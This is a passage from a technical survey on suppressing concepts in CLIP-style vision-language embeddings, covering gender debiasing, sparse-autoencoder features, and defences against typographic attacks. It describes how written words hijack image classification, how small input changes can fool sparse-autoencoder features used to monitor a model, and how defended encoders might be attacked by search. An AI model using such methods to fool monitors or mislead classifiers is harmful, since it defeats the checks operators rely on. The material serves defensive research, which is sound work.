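where the columns of $Z_f$ and $Z_m$ are embeddings of matching female and male prompts. The second term steers female prompts towards male ones (for male-dominated occupations they swap the two). The majority share fell to 67.8%, with little change in image quality. The same recipe made pictures of skies and forests darker when the prompt left the lighting open. But this is substitution rather than removal, and it requires the developer to know in advance which way the generator leans.

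### Removing gender only where it is not stated

A projection applied to every prompt also deletes attributes that the user asked for. In an example from Hirota and colleagues, Stable Diffusion drew men for "a female doctor" after projection had removed gender from the text embeddings. They instead train a small network to adjust the text embeddings, using captions whose gendered words have been replaced. The training makes "a person is eating salad" equally similar to the versions with "woman" and "man", and a further loss keeps the embeddings of the original captions from changing. On the occupation queries that projection had made worse, gender skew fell from 0.337 to 0.145.

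Lin and colleagues addressed the same difficulty in image captioning. A captioning model should write "a person" when the picture leaves gender unclear, as when the subject faces away from the camera, and "a woman" when the picture makes that clear. They took 5,000 pairs of synthetic images that differ only in the subject's gender, computed the differences between the model's internal states for each pair, and kept the two or so strongest directions. If a new picture's component along the first direction falls below a threshold, they treat the subject's gender as unclear and project gender out of the model's state. Otherwise they leave the state unchanged. Unlike the text-only edits, this one is applied only when the component is small, and it acts on states that already combine the picture with the text prompt.

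The test used COCO photographs that annotators had labelled as showing a man, a woman or someone of unclear gender. Each figure is the percentage of captions that contain a gendered word.

| | LLaVA-1.5, gender unclear | LLaVA-1.5, gender clear | LLaVA-NeXT, gender unclear | LLaVA-NeXT, gender clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.22 | 80.27 | 15.87 | 72.55 |
| Projection for all pictures | 20.29 | 61.92 | 11.33 | 55.52 |
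| Projection below the threshold | 23.01 | 68.74 | 12.27 | 64.06 |

The threshold preserved some legitimate uses of gendered words while keeping most of the reduction, but it still misclassified many pictures. On LLaVA-1.5, it removed gendered words from 13% of captions where gender was unclear and from nearly 12% where it was clear. Pictures with clear and unclear gender overlap along the gender direction, so any threshold will miss some that need the edit and edit some that don't. Instructing the model not to guess gender had the same problem. The stronger of two wordings cut the share of gendered captions to 16.34% where gender was unclear, but also to 54.92% where it was clear.

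## Whether images and text use the same direction for a concept

Deleting a direction from a caption's embedding changes how the caption scores against pictures, whether or not the image encoder uses that direction for the same concept. Deleting a concept from a picture's embedding is harder, because it requires the direction that represents the concept in pictures. A developer who has only words can find the text direction. If text embeddings form from averages of pictures, as the theory in the first section suggests, that direction should work for pictures too. Measurements on trained models suggest that the two directions are clearly related but often tens of degrees apart.

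### Splitting embeddings into features

Most of these measurements use sparse autoencoders, whose learned directions are called features. A sparse autoencoder has far more features than the embedding has entries, but uses only a handful for any one input. Given an embedding $x$, it computes a code $z$ and then rebuilds the embedding from it:

$$z=\Pi(W^\top x+b),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i z_i\,d_i.$$

The matrix $W$ and vector $b$ are learned weights, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i \ge 0$ is the strength of that feature in the input. The function $\Pi$ sets most entries of the code to zero, for example by keeping only the $k$ largest. Training adjusts the weights and directions to minimize the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$. It uses no labels, so people name each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

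Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained such autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of COCO photographs and captions. They did this for CLIP, SigLIP, its successor SigLIP2, and AIMv2, which learns by predicting its input piece by piece instead of contrasting pairs. The autoencoder receives both kinds of embedding without being told which is which, so a feature is free to serve pictures, captions or both. To see which it does, they compared its average strength on the two:

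$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}.$$

A score of 1 means that only pictures activate the feature, 0 means that only captions do, and 0.5 means that both activate it equally. A feature with an average strength of 0.06 on pictures and 0.02 on captions scores 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75.

In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that "almost all" features belong to a single modality, though they show this in histograms and give no count. The split was sharper when they weighted each feature by its average strength, so the strongest features are also the most exclusive to one modality.

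They also tested whether the same features appear across training runs. They trained five autoencoders with different random starts on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, each with 4,096 features, and matched the features of each pair of autoencoders to maximize total similarity. The average similarity between matched features was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 among the top 512 features from each run, which carried about 99% of the total activation. These stable features cover common content, such as "red" or "two women". Features for yaks or Valentine's Day hearts are interpretable but may not reappear in another run. The strongest features also stayed much the same when the training mixture varied from five pictures per caption to five captions per picture, although the number of features for each modality changed.

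This complicates suppression, because the concept a developer wants to suppress, such as a particular extremist symbol, may well be rare. One autoencoder may have a clean feature for it while another does not, even though the model's embeddings are identical.

### How separate features connect a picture with its caption

If pictures and captions mostly activate different features, it may seem odd that the model can match them at all. It can because two different features may still point in similar directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure this with a Bridge Score, which for image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ is

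$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j).$$

The expectation is over matching pairs of pictures and captions. The score is high if the two features tend to be active together and their directions are close. By the decoding formula, the Bridge Scores of all feature pairs add up to the average dot product between a rebuilt picture embedding and its rebuilt caption embedding. Each score is therefore one feature pair's contribution to the similarity that CLIP's training maximises.

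The links are often many-to-many. For example, an image feature for surfboards connects to a cluster of text features for different descriptions of surfing scenes. Switching off one of those text features would leave the other links in place. Two features can also score high without sharing a meaning, because the formula does not correct for how common each feature is. A feature active on nearly every picture and one active on nearly every caption will score well if their directions happen to be close.

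Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested each feature's direction as a classifier by projecting every embedding onto it and measuring how well the projections separated images from captions. The strongest features often separated them very well. But many others, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than chance, even though they were active almost exclusively for one modality.

Their explanation is the cutoff in $\Pi$. Suppose a surfboard feature gets a raw score of 0.30 from a typical surfing photograph and 0.26 from a typical surfing caption, and $\Pi$ keeps only scores above 0.28. The feature then looks exclusive to pictures, although its raw scores hardly differ. Counting single-modality features can therefore exaggerate how differently a model treats pictures and text, so it is better to measure the directions themselves.

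### The angle between paired directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, used a separate autoencoder for each modality, so that images and captions did not have to share one set of features. They ran both autoencoders on matching image-caption pairs from COCO and computed the correlation between every image feature and every text feature. A high correlation suggests that two features represent the same concept. They then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two features' directions.

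In CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, the better correlated pairs of features were closer together, but even those with correlations of 0.8 or more did not cluster near zero distance. Larger versions of the four models showed the same pattern. One pair of CLIP features that responded to baseball in both modalities had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, which is an angle of about 55 degrees. A pair for policemen had a distance of 0.50, or about 60 degrees. Lee and colleagues took 0.5 as representative when they designed their tests on synthetic data.

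Part of this distance is probably estimation error, since two autoencoders trained on the same embeddings don't find exactly the same directions. In the SigLIP2 retraining experiment, common features had a similarity of 0.92 between runs. This suggests an error of roughly 0.08 for common features, which is much too small to account for distances of 0.42 or 0.50. For rare features, the error could easily be larger than the real difference between image and text directions.

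The study also proves that any modality gap implies at least one concept with different directions in the two modalities, but the proof assumes that a picture and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths. A real caption leaves out most of what is in the picture, which alone would keep their similarity below 1, so the measured distances are better evidence than the proof.

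Lee and colleagues suggest that the training objective may explain why the directions differ. In their model, the average similarity of matching pairs is approximately a sum over concepts. Each concept contributes the dot product of its image and text directions, weighted by its average squared strength. Aligning a concept that is often active therefore lowers the loss more than aligning a rare one, and a model with limited data or capacity may never align the rare ones. If this explanation is right, text directions will be least reliable for unusual concepts.

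They used their method to add concepts to picture embeddings. For each of COCO's 80 object categories, they found the text feature that best separated captions mentioning the object from other captions, then found the image feature that correlated with it. They added that image feature's direction to the embeddings of 100 pictures without the object and searched for the nearest test images. This retrieved pictures of the object more reliably than autoencoders whose training rewarded using one feature for both modalities. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the angle, because the autoencoders differed in other ways too. But a developer who starts from words can use the method to find the image direction, though it requires a large set of captioned pictures.

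### What a text direction leaves in a picture

The angle between the text and image directions for a concept matters most when removing the concept. Let $u$ be the text direction and $v$ the image direction, both of length one, with an angle $\theta$ between them. A picture that contains the concept has a component $av$ in its embedding. Projecting out the text direction removes the part along $u$, of length $a\cos\theta$, and leaves a part of length $a\sin\theta$. At 60 degrees, $\sin\theta$ is 0.866, so 87% of the component's length remains.

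| Angle between the directions | Cosine similarity | Length left after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 50% |
| 55° (baseball) | 0.58 | 81% |
| 60° (policeman) | 0.50 | 87% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 100% |

Caption-based tests would miss any part of a picture's concept component that remains after an edit removes the text direction $u$. Suppose the picture's component has length 0.4 and a cosine of 0.5 with $u$, and a caption about the concept has a component of 0.4 along $u$. Before the edit, the concept adds $0.4\times0.4\times0.5=0.08$ to their similarity. Afterwards it adds zero, but the picture's embedding still contains a component of length 0.35 that comes from the concept, and a linear probe trained on edited embeddings could use it. The gender edit to CLIP-Lite could have passed its caption-based test in the same way.

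Text directions still work well for finding images of a concept, because a cosine similarity of 0.5 between the text and image directions is much higher than chance. In a space of 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value. A similarity of 0.5 is enough to rank pictures of policemen above other pictures, but not to erase the concept, because removing a direction that only partly overlaps with it leaves the rest in place. A developer who wants to erase a concept from image embeddings should therefore estimate the direction from images, or delete both the image and text directions.

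These angles apply to directions that autoencoders found. The angle for the same concept might be different if the directions were computed as the difference between the embeddings of two prompts, or between the average embeddings of two sets of pictures.

### Whether the autoencoder creates the split

One objection is that the tool used to find the features creates the split between image features and text features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a matching pursuit autoencoder, which picks the feature that best fits the embedding, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. An ordinary autoencoder scores all its features against the original embedding at once.

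On CLIP embeddings of COCO pictures and captions, ordinary autoencoders again produced modality scores near 0 and 1. Matching pursuit produced a much flatter distribution, with many features in the middle, and the other models Costa and colleagues tried gave similar results. They suggest that the first steps of matching pursuit capture what is specific to each modality, and later steps capture what pictures and captions have in common. This hypothesis is plausible, and the result shows that the number of shared features depends heavily on the method used to extract them. But a middling score means only that a feature is active on both pictures and captions, which may not be about the same thing.

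The two descriptions are also more compatible than they look. Take two directions 60 degrees apart, let $h$ be the direction halfway between them, and let $n$ be perpendicular to $h$ in the same plane. Then

$$v=0.87\,h+0.5\,n,\qquad u=0.87\,h-0.5\,n.$$

One autoencoder might learn two features for a concept, $u$ for captions and $v$ for pictures. Another might learn a shared feature $h$ and a smaller correction that depends on the modality. Both describe the same embeddings. With either autoencoder, deleting $u$ from a picture's embedding leaves 87% of the concept's length, and deleting $h$ still leaves 50%.

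Forcing an ordinary autoencoder to share features makes its reconstructions less accurate for the same reason. Lee and colleagues show that if one feature must represent both directions, the best choice is $h$, and the rebuilt embedding loses a fraction $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ of the concept's squared length, or a quarter at 60 degrees. They compared several methods on CLIP, testing image-to-text search and ImageNet labelling with the sparse codes alone.

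| Autoencoder | Rebuilding error (COCO) | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One, with a loss that rewards shared features | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Two, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two, features matched by correlation | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Matching the features after training gave the best search results without increasing the error. But all of these figures are far below CLIP's results with its ordinary embeddings, so the codes leave out a lot that the model uses.

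Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, grouped the patches of each picture into coherent regions and added a loss that trained the autoencoder to use the same features throughout a region and different features in different regions. The loss applied only to pictures, but the features' meanings became more consistent between pictures and text, by 3.08% on average. This gain is small, and language models judged the consistency. The test also used the internal layers of Qwen2.5-VL, a chat assistant that processes image patches and words in one network, so it is weak evidence about the outputs of two contrastive encoders.

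In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence that images and text can share features. They trained CLIP to have sparse embeddings from the start, rather than analysing a finished model. To do this, they set negative entries of the output to zero and expanded the output from 768 entries to 55,296. In the sparser of their two large models, about 0.5% of entries were active for a typical input. Most entries responded to both pictures and text, and already did so after 1% of training. For example, the words that most strongly activate the "dog" entry fit the photographs, logos and lettering that also activate it.

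The sparser model averaged 75.1% accuracy on six classification sets, the same as an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison. It did worse at search on COCO, ranking the right caption first for 57.0% of pictures, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary CLIP. Qin and colleagues suspect that it concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions tend to mention several things.

This design makes it almost inevitable that images and text share features. When no entry can be negative, only entries active in both an image and a caption can increase their dot product. In ordinary CLIP, two different features can also increase it. The model therefore shows that good classification is possible with shared features, but not that ordinary CLIP has them. Qin and colleagues caution that findings about their sparse models do not transfer directly to existing dense ones.

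A shared feature makes it simpler to use text to suppress a concept in an image's embedding. Qin and colleagues connected the sparser model to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and asked the resulting assistant to name the main subject of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. For each picture, they used the text encoder to find the entries most active for the correct label, set those entries to zero in the picture's embedding, and raised the entries for another label chosen at random. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the new one. It is unclear how much the deletion contributed, because raising the new label's entries more also moved the answers further from the correct label. Strong boosts to many entries also made the assistant produce abnormally long answers.

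### Editing a picture's embedding with a caption

Features also allow finer edits than deleting one fixed direction. Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *TEVI*, use a caption to decide which parts of a picture's embedding to keep. They start from the observation that a picture contains much more than its caption mentions, which may be one reason why the two embeddings match poorly. Their system encodes the picture with a sparse autoencoder, and a small network turns the caption $q$ into a mask with a value $m_i(q)$ between 0 and 1 for each feature. The edited embedding is

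$$\hat x_q=\sum_i m_i(q)\,z_i\,d_i+b_0,$$

where $b_0$ is a constant vector. CLIP's image encoder and the autoencoder stay fixed. The mask network and the text encoder train on the usual contrastive loss, which rewards masks that bring the edited picture closer to its caption than to others.

A first test used artificial pictures of handwritten digits that vary in six attributes, including colour and stroke thickness, with 26 possible values in all. Mahajan and colleagues gave the autoencoder 26 features and fixed their directions to the text embeddings of those values. Setting the three thickness features to zero reduced the accuracy of thickness labels to about chance, while accuracy on the other attributes stayed close to its original level. The labels came from comparisons with text embeddings, so this test shares the weakness of other caption-based checks. Unlike projection, the method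 rebuilds the embedding from the remaining features, so it also removes any part of the thickness signal that lies off the text directions, unless another feature carries it. However, the embedding also loses all other information that the features fail to capture.

Mahajan and colleagues then let the autoencoder learn its own directions and trained the mask. Attributes that the caption mentioned could still be predicted after masking, while accuracy on those it omitted fell to near chance. A mask trained directly on the entries of the CLIP embedding had almost no effect, so the method needed to split the embedding into features first. In one search for digits that were red and had a second attribute, conditioning on "red" alone raised the number of red digits among the top six results from four to six and cut the number with the second attribute from six to three. On models trained on natural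 images, they report better search results when the system reorders the original model's candidates.

This is a limited way to suppress a concept because whoever writes the caption controls the mask. If the caption mentions the unwanted concept, the system keeps it. A safeguard would need a mask that the user cannot influence, such as a fixed list of features to switch off. Some defences against typographic attacks work this way.

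### Attacks on the tools that read concepts

An attacker can also target the tool that reads the concepts. Brown and Kvinge showed this in 2021 for methods that learn a concept direction from example pictures and then test how much a classifier relies on it. Small, optimised changes to the examples could make stripes appear unimportant to a classifier's recognition of zebras, even though the classifier itself had not changed. This attack requires access to the examples, which a careful developer can protect.

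At least in language models, small changes to a prompt can alter which sparse autoencoder features it activates. In 2025, Li, Srinivas and colleagues searched for such changes and found them in most of the settings they tried. The changes usually had little effect on the language model's own output, so an operator who relied on those features to monitor the model could get a false reading.

No equivalent attack on an autoencoder for shared image-text embeddings appears to have been published. The retraining experiments measured stability under different random starts and data, which is a much easier test than inputs chosen by an attacker. An attack would probably work, because pixels can be adjusted more finely than words and the cutoff in $\Pi$ can remove a feature from the code entirely after a slight drop in its score.

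## Written words that override what a picture shows

Typographic attacks work because CLIP's image encoder represents a written word partly as the thing it names, so a note with "pizza" written on it moves a picture's embedding towards captions about pizza. Several groups have tried to suppress this response while preserving the encoder's other abilities.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

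In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons (single entries in a layer's output) near the end of CLIP's image encoder. Some responded to the same person or thing in photographs, drawings and pictures of its written name. One, for example, responded to images of Spider-Man and to the word "spider".

OpenAI pointed out in *Multimodal neurons* that this degree of abstraction makes a new kind of attack possible. If a neuron responds both to pizzas and to the word "pizza", later computations cannot use it to distinguish the two. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes the best-known demonstrations. CLIP labelled an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a dog with the word "pizza" on it as a pizza. Dollar signs placed over a poodle also caused CLIP to label it a piggy bank.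 In an example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, CLIP assigned a probability of 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat" for a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times.

Relying on written words helps CLIP in training, because the writing on shop signs, packaging and book covers often names the object it is attached to and so helps predict the caption. The set of labels makes the problem worse, because a zero-shot classifier choosing between "apple" and "iPod" has no option for an apple with a note that says "iPod" stuck to it.

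### Separating spelling from meaning

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found evidence that CLIP both recognises whole words as if they were objects and reads letters. Without using the text encoder, they classified photographs by comparing them with pictures of the class names printed on a white background. This gave the right class for 10.58% of ImageNet photographs and 15.58% of photographs of places, while guessing would be right less than 0.3% of the time. The image encoder therefore puts pictures of a printed word somewhat near photographs of the thing it names. CLIP could also match a picture of a random letter string to the text encoder's embedding of that string. It picked the right one of 20,000 strings 61.77% of the time, compared with 76.38% for real words. Because random strings have no meaning, CLIP must represent spelling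 to some extent separately from meaning.

Materzyńska and colleagues then looked for a part of the embedding space that holds the visual content without the spelling. They trained a matrix $W$ that maps the 512 entries of an embedding to a smaller number, using ImageNet photographs with a word or a random string written on each. Their loss sorts pairs of embeddings into two kinds:

- Visual pairs: a photograph and its caption, the same photograph with writing on it and that caption, and the photograph with and without the writing.
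- Spelling pairs: a picture of the string alone and the string as text, the photograph with writing and the string as text, and the photograph with writing and the picture of the string alone.

To forget spelling, $W$ should bring visual pairs together and push spelling pairs apart:

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\sum_{\text{visual}}L-\sum_{\text{spelling}}L+\gamma\,\|I-WW^\top\|.$$

Each $L$ is the usual contrastive loss on one kind of pair, and the last term keeps $W$ close to a plain projection. Without it, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 50.37% to 12.89%. Reversing the signs of the two sums gives a projection that keeps spelling and discards the rest. (The final versions left out some of the terms on the side to be forgotten.)

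| | Original CLIP | Forget spelling (256 entries) | Keep spelling (64 entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, clean photographs | 56.72% | 50.37% | 0.19% |
| ImageNet accuracy, photographs with writing | 33.04% | 40.62% | 0.13% |
| Picture of a real word matched to its text | 76.27% | 1.39% | 91.89% |
| Picture of a nonsense string matched to its text | 61.88% | 0.09% | 88.15% |
| Real word on a photograph matched to its text | 62.57% | 0.18% | 90.30% |

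The projection that keeps spelling recognises written words better than CLIP itself, but almost nothing else. The projection that removes spelling is less selective, gaining 7.6 points on photographs with writing but losing 6.4 on those without. Materzyńska and colleagues got their best results by discarding 256 dimensions, half of the space. Deleting 64 should have been enough if spelling occupied 64 dimensions of its own.

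Some information about spelling also survives the projection. Afterward, CLIP could hardly ever match a word on a photograph to its text, but when it compared the photograph with pictures of words, it found the right one out of about 20,000 in 9.14% of cases, more than a thousand times the rate of guessing. A test that uses only the text encoder misses this information, just as caption-based tests can miss what a text direction leaves in a picture.

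Materzyńska and colleagues tested the forgetting projection with an image generator that adjusts a picture until its CLIP embedding matches that of a prompt. With ordinary CLIP embeddings, prompts such as "peas" and "police" produced the objects along with the letters of the word. When the generator compared embeddings after the projection, it drew the objects without the letters.

### How Dyslexify finds the heads that carry words

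A projection acts on the finished embedding, after the encoder has mixed the writing with everything else in the image. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) instead intervenes earlier, where the writing enters.

The study used vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and keep a vector, or token, for each patch. They also keep a class token, which starts out the same for every picture and becomes the image embedding at the end. In each layer, a dozen or more attention heads pass information between tokens. To update the class token, each head assigns weights that add up to 1 across all the tokens, then gives the class token the weighted average of what the head extracts from them.

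Hufe and colleagues trained two linear probes after every layer to find out where written words reach the class token. They used pictures from a hundred ImageNet classes, each with the name of a wrong class written on it. One probe predicted the object and the other predicted the word. Accuracy for objects rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for words stayed low until about halfway, then rose sharply to more than 99% at the last layer in all five models. Word accuracy increased after attention layers and tended to drop after the layers between them, so the researchers could focus on attention heads when looking for what carries words to the class token.

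They then scored each head by how much it attends to writing. They took 10,000 photographs with little text in them and added words along the bottom two rows of patches. If $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives patch $t$ of picture $x$ for the class token, the score is

$$T_h=\sum_x\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A_{h,t}(x)},$$

where both inner sums leave out the class token's weight on itself. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.40 to the class token, 0.45 to the patches with text and 0.15 to the other patches. Its share for that picture is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. A head that spread its attention evenly over a grid with 14 rows would have a share of 0.14. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy began its steep rise only after the layers that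 contain them.

A high score doesn't prove that a head causes the errors, so the method also tests the model without it. It goes through the heads from the highest score down, removing each one and putting it back if accuracy on pictures with writing does not improve. It stops when accuracy on clean pictures has dropped by a full percentage point, or when removing ten heads in a row has brought no improvement. Removing a head means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. The head still passes information to the patches, and no weight in the model changes.

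A second intervention supports the causal claim. Hufe and colleagues fixed the selected heads' weight on the class token at $\alpha$ and rescaled the weights on the patches to sum to $1-\alpha$. In the example above, raising $\alpha$ from 0.40 to 0.70 halves the weight on every patch. The higher they set $\alpha$, the less often the written word overrode the picture.

The heads themselves seem to use this mechanism. In the smallest model, the highest-scoring head put more attention weight on the image patches when a picture contained writing, and more on the class token when it didn't. Some photographs supposedly free of writing also produced a strong response, and many of these contained watermarks or copyright tags.

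### What the ablation gains and costs

The table gives accuracy on the hundred ImageNet classes. The blurring method is a simple baseline that runs a text detector on each picture and blurs any text it finds.

| Model | Heads removed | With writing: original | With writing: Dyslexify | With writing: blurring | Clean: original | Clean: Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.94% | 66.84% | 68.52% | 74.36% | 75.00% |
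| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.90% | 72.22% | 75.12% | 79.76% | 79.52% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.08% | 75.34% | 79.98% | 83.74% | 83.40% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.70% | 68.76% | 79.56% | 83.24% | 82.58% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.90% | 78.64% | 80.84% | 85.06% | 84.72% |

Dyslexify raised accuracy on pictures with writing by 17 to 22 points and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.66 points. That is a much better trade-off than the linear projection's, although the models and test sets differ. The largest loss on any clean test was 1.74 points, on photographs of aircraft. The defence also worked on photographs of objects with real notes stuck to them, which were not used in the search.

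Blurring did even better in every model, by nearly 11 points in ViT-G, and hardly affected clean accuracy. Blurring has to process every picture, while Dyslexify needs a single search per model and adds no computation afterwards. Still, if the only aim is to resist ordinary written labels, a text detector is probably worth trying before editing the encoder.

The edit is meant to damage the models' ability to read, but it does so only partly. Hufe and colleagues tested the models on picking the word in a picture from a short list. The edit lowered ViT-B's accuracy by 30.50 points, to 25.03%, and ViT-bigG's by 20.37 points, to 54.47%. The larger model's embedding therefore still contains a good deal of information about spelling, and the edit mainly stops that information from outweighing the object.

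Text in images can matter in medicine, where scans and photographs often carry labels. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP model that other researchers had adapted to classify skin lesions. Adding a misleading word to one set of melanoma pictures cut the model's accuracy from 84.10% to 62.10%. After attention heads were removed, accuracy was 81.40% on those pictures and 84.40% on pictures without the added word.

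Dyslexify has a more serious limit in other systems that use CLIP's image encoder. Chat assistants such as LLaVA take the patch tokens as well as, or instead of, the class token. The defence doesn't change the patch tokens, so the written word still reaches the language model.

### Removing features instead of heads

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) removed individual features rather than whole heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of a CLIP image encoder and selected the features whose average activity was clearly higher on pictures with writing than on the same pictures without it. They added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one of these, then set the resulting 495 of 49,152 features to zero. The list is fixed, so a user cannot influence it.

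They compared the result with Defense-Prefix, a method that Azuma and Matsui introduced in 2023. It learns one extra token and inserts it before the class name in every caption, leaving the image encoder unchanged. They ran the comparison on RTA-100 (1,000 pictures with misleading words), PAINT (110 photographs of objects with notes on them) and a set of 180 such photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues.

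| Defence (ViT-B/32) | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Joseph and colleagues claim the best results so far, but used alone, their method beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, where one percentage point is about one photograph. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Combining the two methods worked best on the Materzyńska set, which suggests that the text-side and image-side edits correct partly different errors. These figures can't be compared directly with Dyslexify's because the encoders differ and start from different accuracies.

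### Finding the heads with few or no labels

Dyslexify needs pictures with known classes because it checks accuracy after each removal. Two 2026 methods from one research group avoid most of this work by analyzing what an attention head passes on as well as where it attends.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, drew many random directions in each head's output space. For a direction $u$, let $V_j$ be the component along $u$ of what the head extracts from patch $j$, and let $F=\sum_k A_kV_k$ be the component that reaches the receiving token. The effect on $F$ of slightly raising the head's raw attention score for patch $j$ is

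$$A_j\,(V_j-F).$$

If two patches each have a weight of 0.30 and $F$ is 0.2, a patch with $V_j=0.8$ gets 0.30 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18, while a patch with $V_j=0.2$ gets zero because more attention to it would change nothing. Dyslexify's score would count the two equally. For each head, Liu and colleagues averaged the positive values separately over patches with text and over the other patches, and used the text patches' share of the total as the head's score. They searched only the last fifth of the network and selected heads whose scores stood out within their layer. In those heads, they set $\alpha$ to 1 so that the class token received nothing from the patches.

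The search used 1,280 pictures with text added at the edges and took under a minute per model. Dyslexify's search took almost seven hours for ViT-H on the full training set, although Hufe and colleagues report finding nearly the same heads with a much smaller sample.

The group's other method, in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), trains a separate sparse encoder for each head and uses one of two scores. The first is the text share just described, with learned features in place of random directions. The second, the clarity score, is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the pictures that most activate a feature, and it needs neither labels nor added text. Clarity is low for a feature that responds to writing, because it activates on product labels, book covers and engraved plaques, which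 have little else in common, whereas the pictures that activate a duck feature resemble one another.

The comparison below averages accuracy over the five model sizes that Hufe and colleagues used. "Edited ImageNet" is a set of photographs to which an image-editing model added neon signs, billboards and other realistic text.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska set | Edited ImageNet | Clean ImageNet-100 |
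|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 54.8% | 51.3% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify, small sample | 67.0% | 70.1% | 67.6% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Dyslexify, original results | 68.5% | 72.2% | 70.7% | – | 81.0% |
| Random directions | 71.7% | 74.7% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Learned features, text share | 70.8% | 71.6% | 75.8% | 76.7% | 81.1% |
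| Learned features, clarity | 69.9% | 70.9% | 82.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% |

The random-direction method has the highest average on three of the four attacked sets. Its lead over Dyslexify shrinks to 3.2 points on RTA-100 and 2.5 on PAINT when Dyslexify uses all of its data. The results on the Materzyńska set are less reliable because the two papers start from different accuracies for the unedited models (51.3% and 45.6%). Training a dictionary of features does not seem to help with the text share. In a test on two models, an even simpler ratio of gradients, which uses no features, ranked the heads by their actual effect better than the learned features did.

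The choice of heads matters in these encoders. For each model, the learned-feature study removed 20 random sets of late heads, matching the size of its own selections. On average, this changed accuracy on attacked pictures by between −5.1 and +7.9 points and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 4 to 12 points. Selecting heads by clarity beat the best random draw for every model, though by only 0.2 points for ViT-bigG.

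When heads selected by clarity were removed for every picture, ViT-bigG's accuracy on clean pictures fell by 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues therefore tried suppressing a head only when its contribution to the class token was unusually large compared with its contributions on clean pictures. This reduced the loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the protection. Average accuracy on RTA-100 was 67.7%, compared with 69.9% when the heads were always removed.

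Both studies also tried to protect the patch tokens, which Dyslexify does not protect, by zeroing the selected heads' entire output in the image encoders of chat assistants, but the gains were small. In Liu and colleagues' random-direction study, accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose from 70.11% to 71.69% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 44.35% to 46.07% for Gemma3-4B, and did not change for InternVL3.5-14B. In the learned-feature study, removing random heads from the same layers worked about as well on the easy and medium questions. The evidence that a small set of heads carries written information is therefore strong for the class token in CLIP but weak for the assistants.

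### Attackers who know the defence

All of these accuracies come from fixed sets of pictures not tailored to any particular defence. Neither Dyslexify nor the two later head-removal methods was tested against an attacker who knew which heads were missing. Hufe and colleagues consider such a test infeasible because an attacker cannot compute a gradient through the choice of a word. But an attacker could search without gradients by trying many words, fonts, sizes and positions on a copy of the defended model and keeping what works. Copies are easy to get because Hufe and colleagues have released their edited models.

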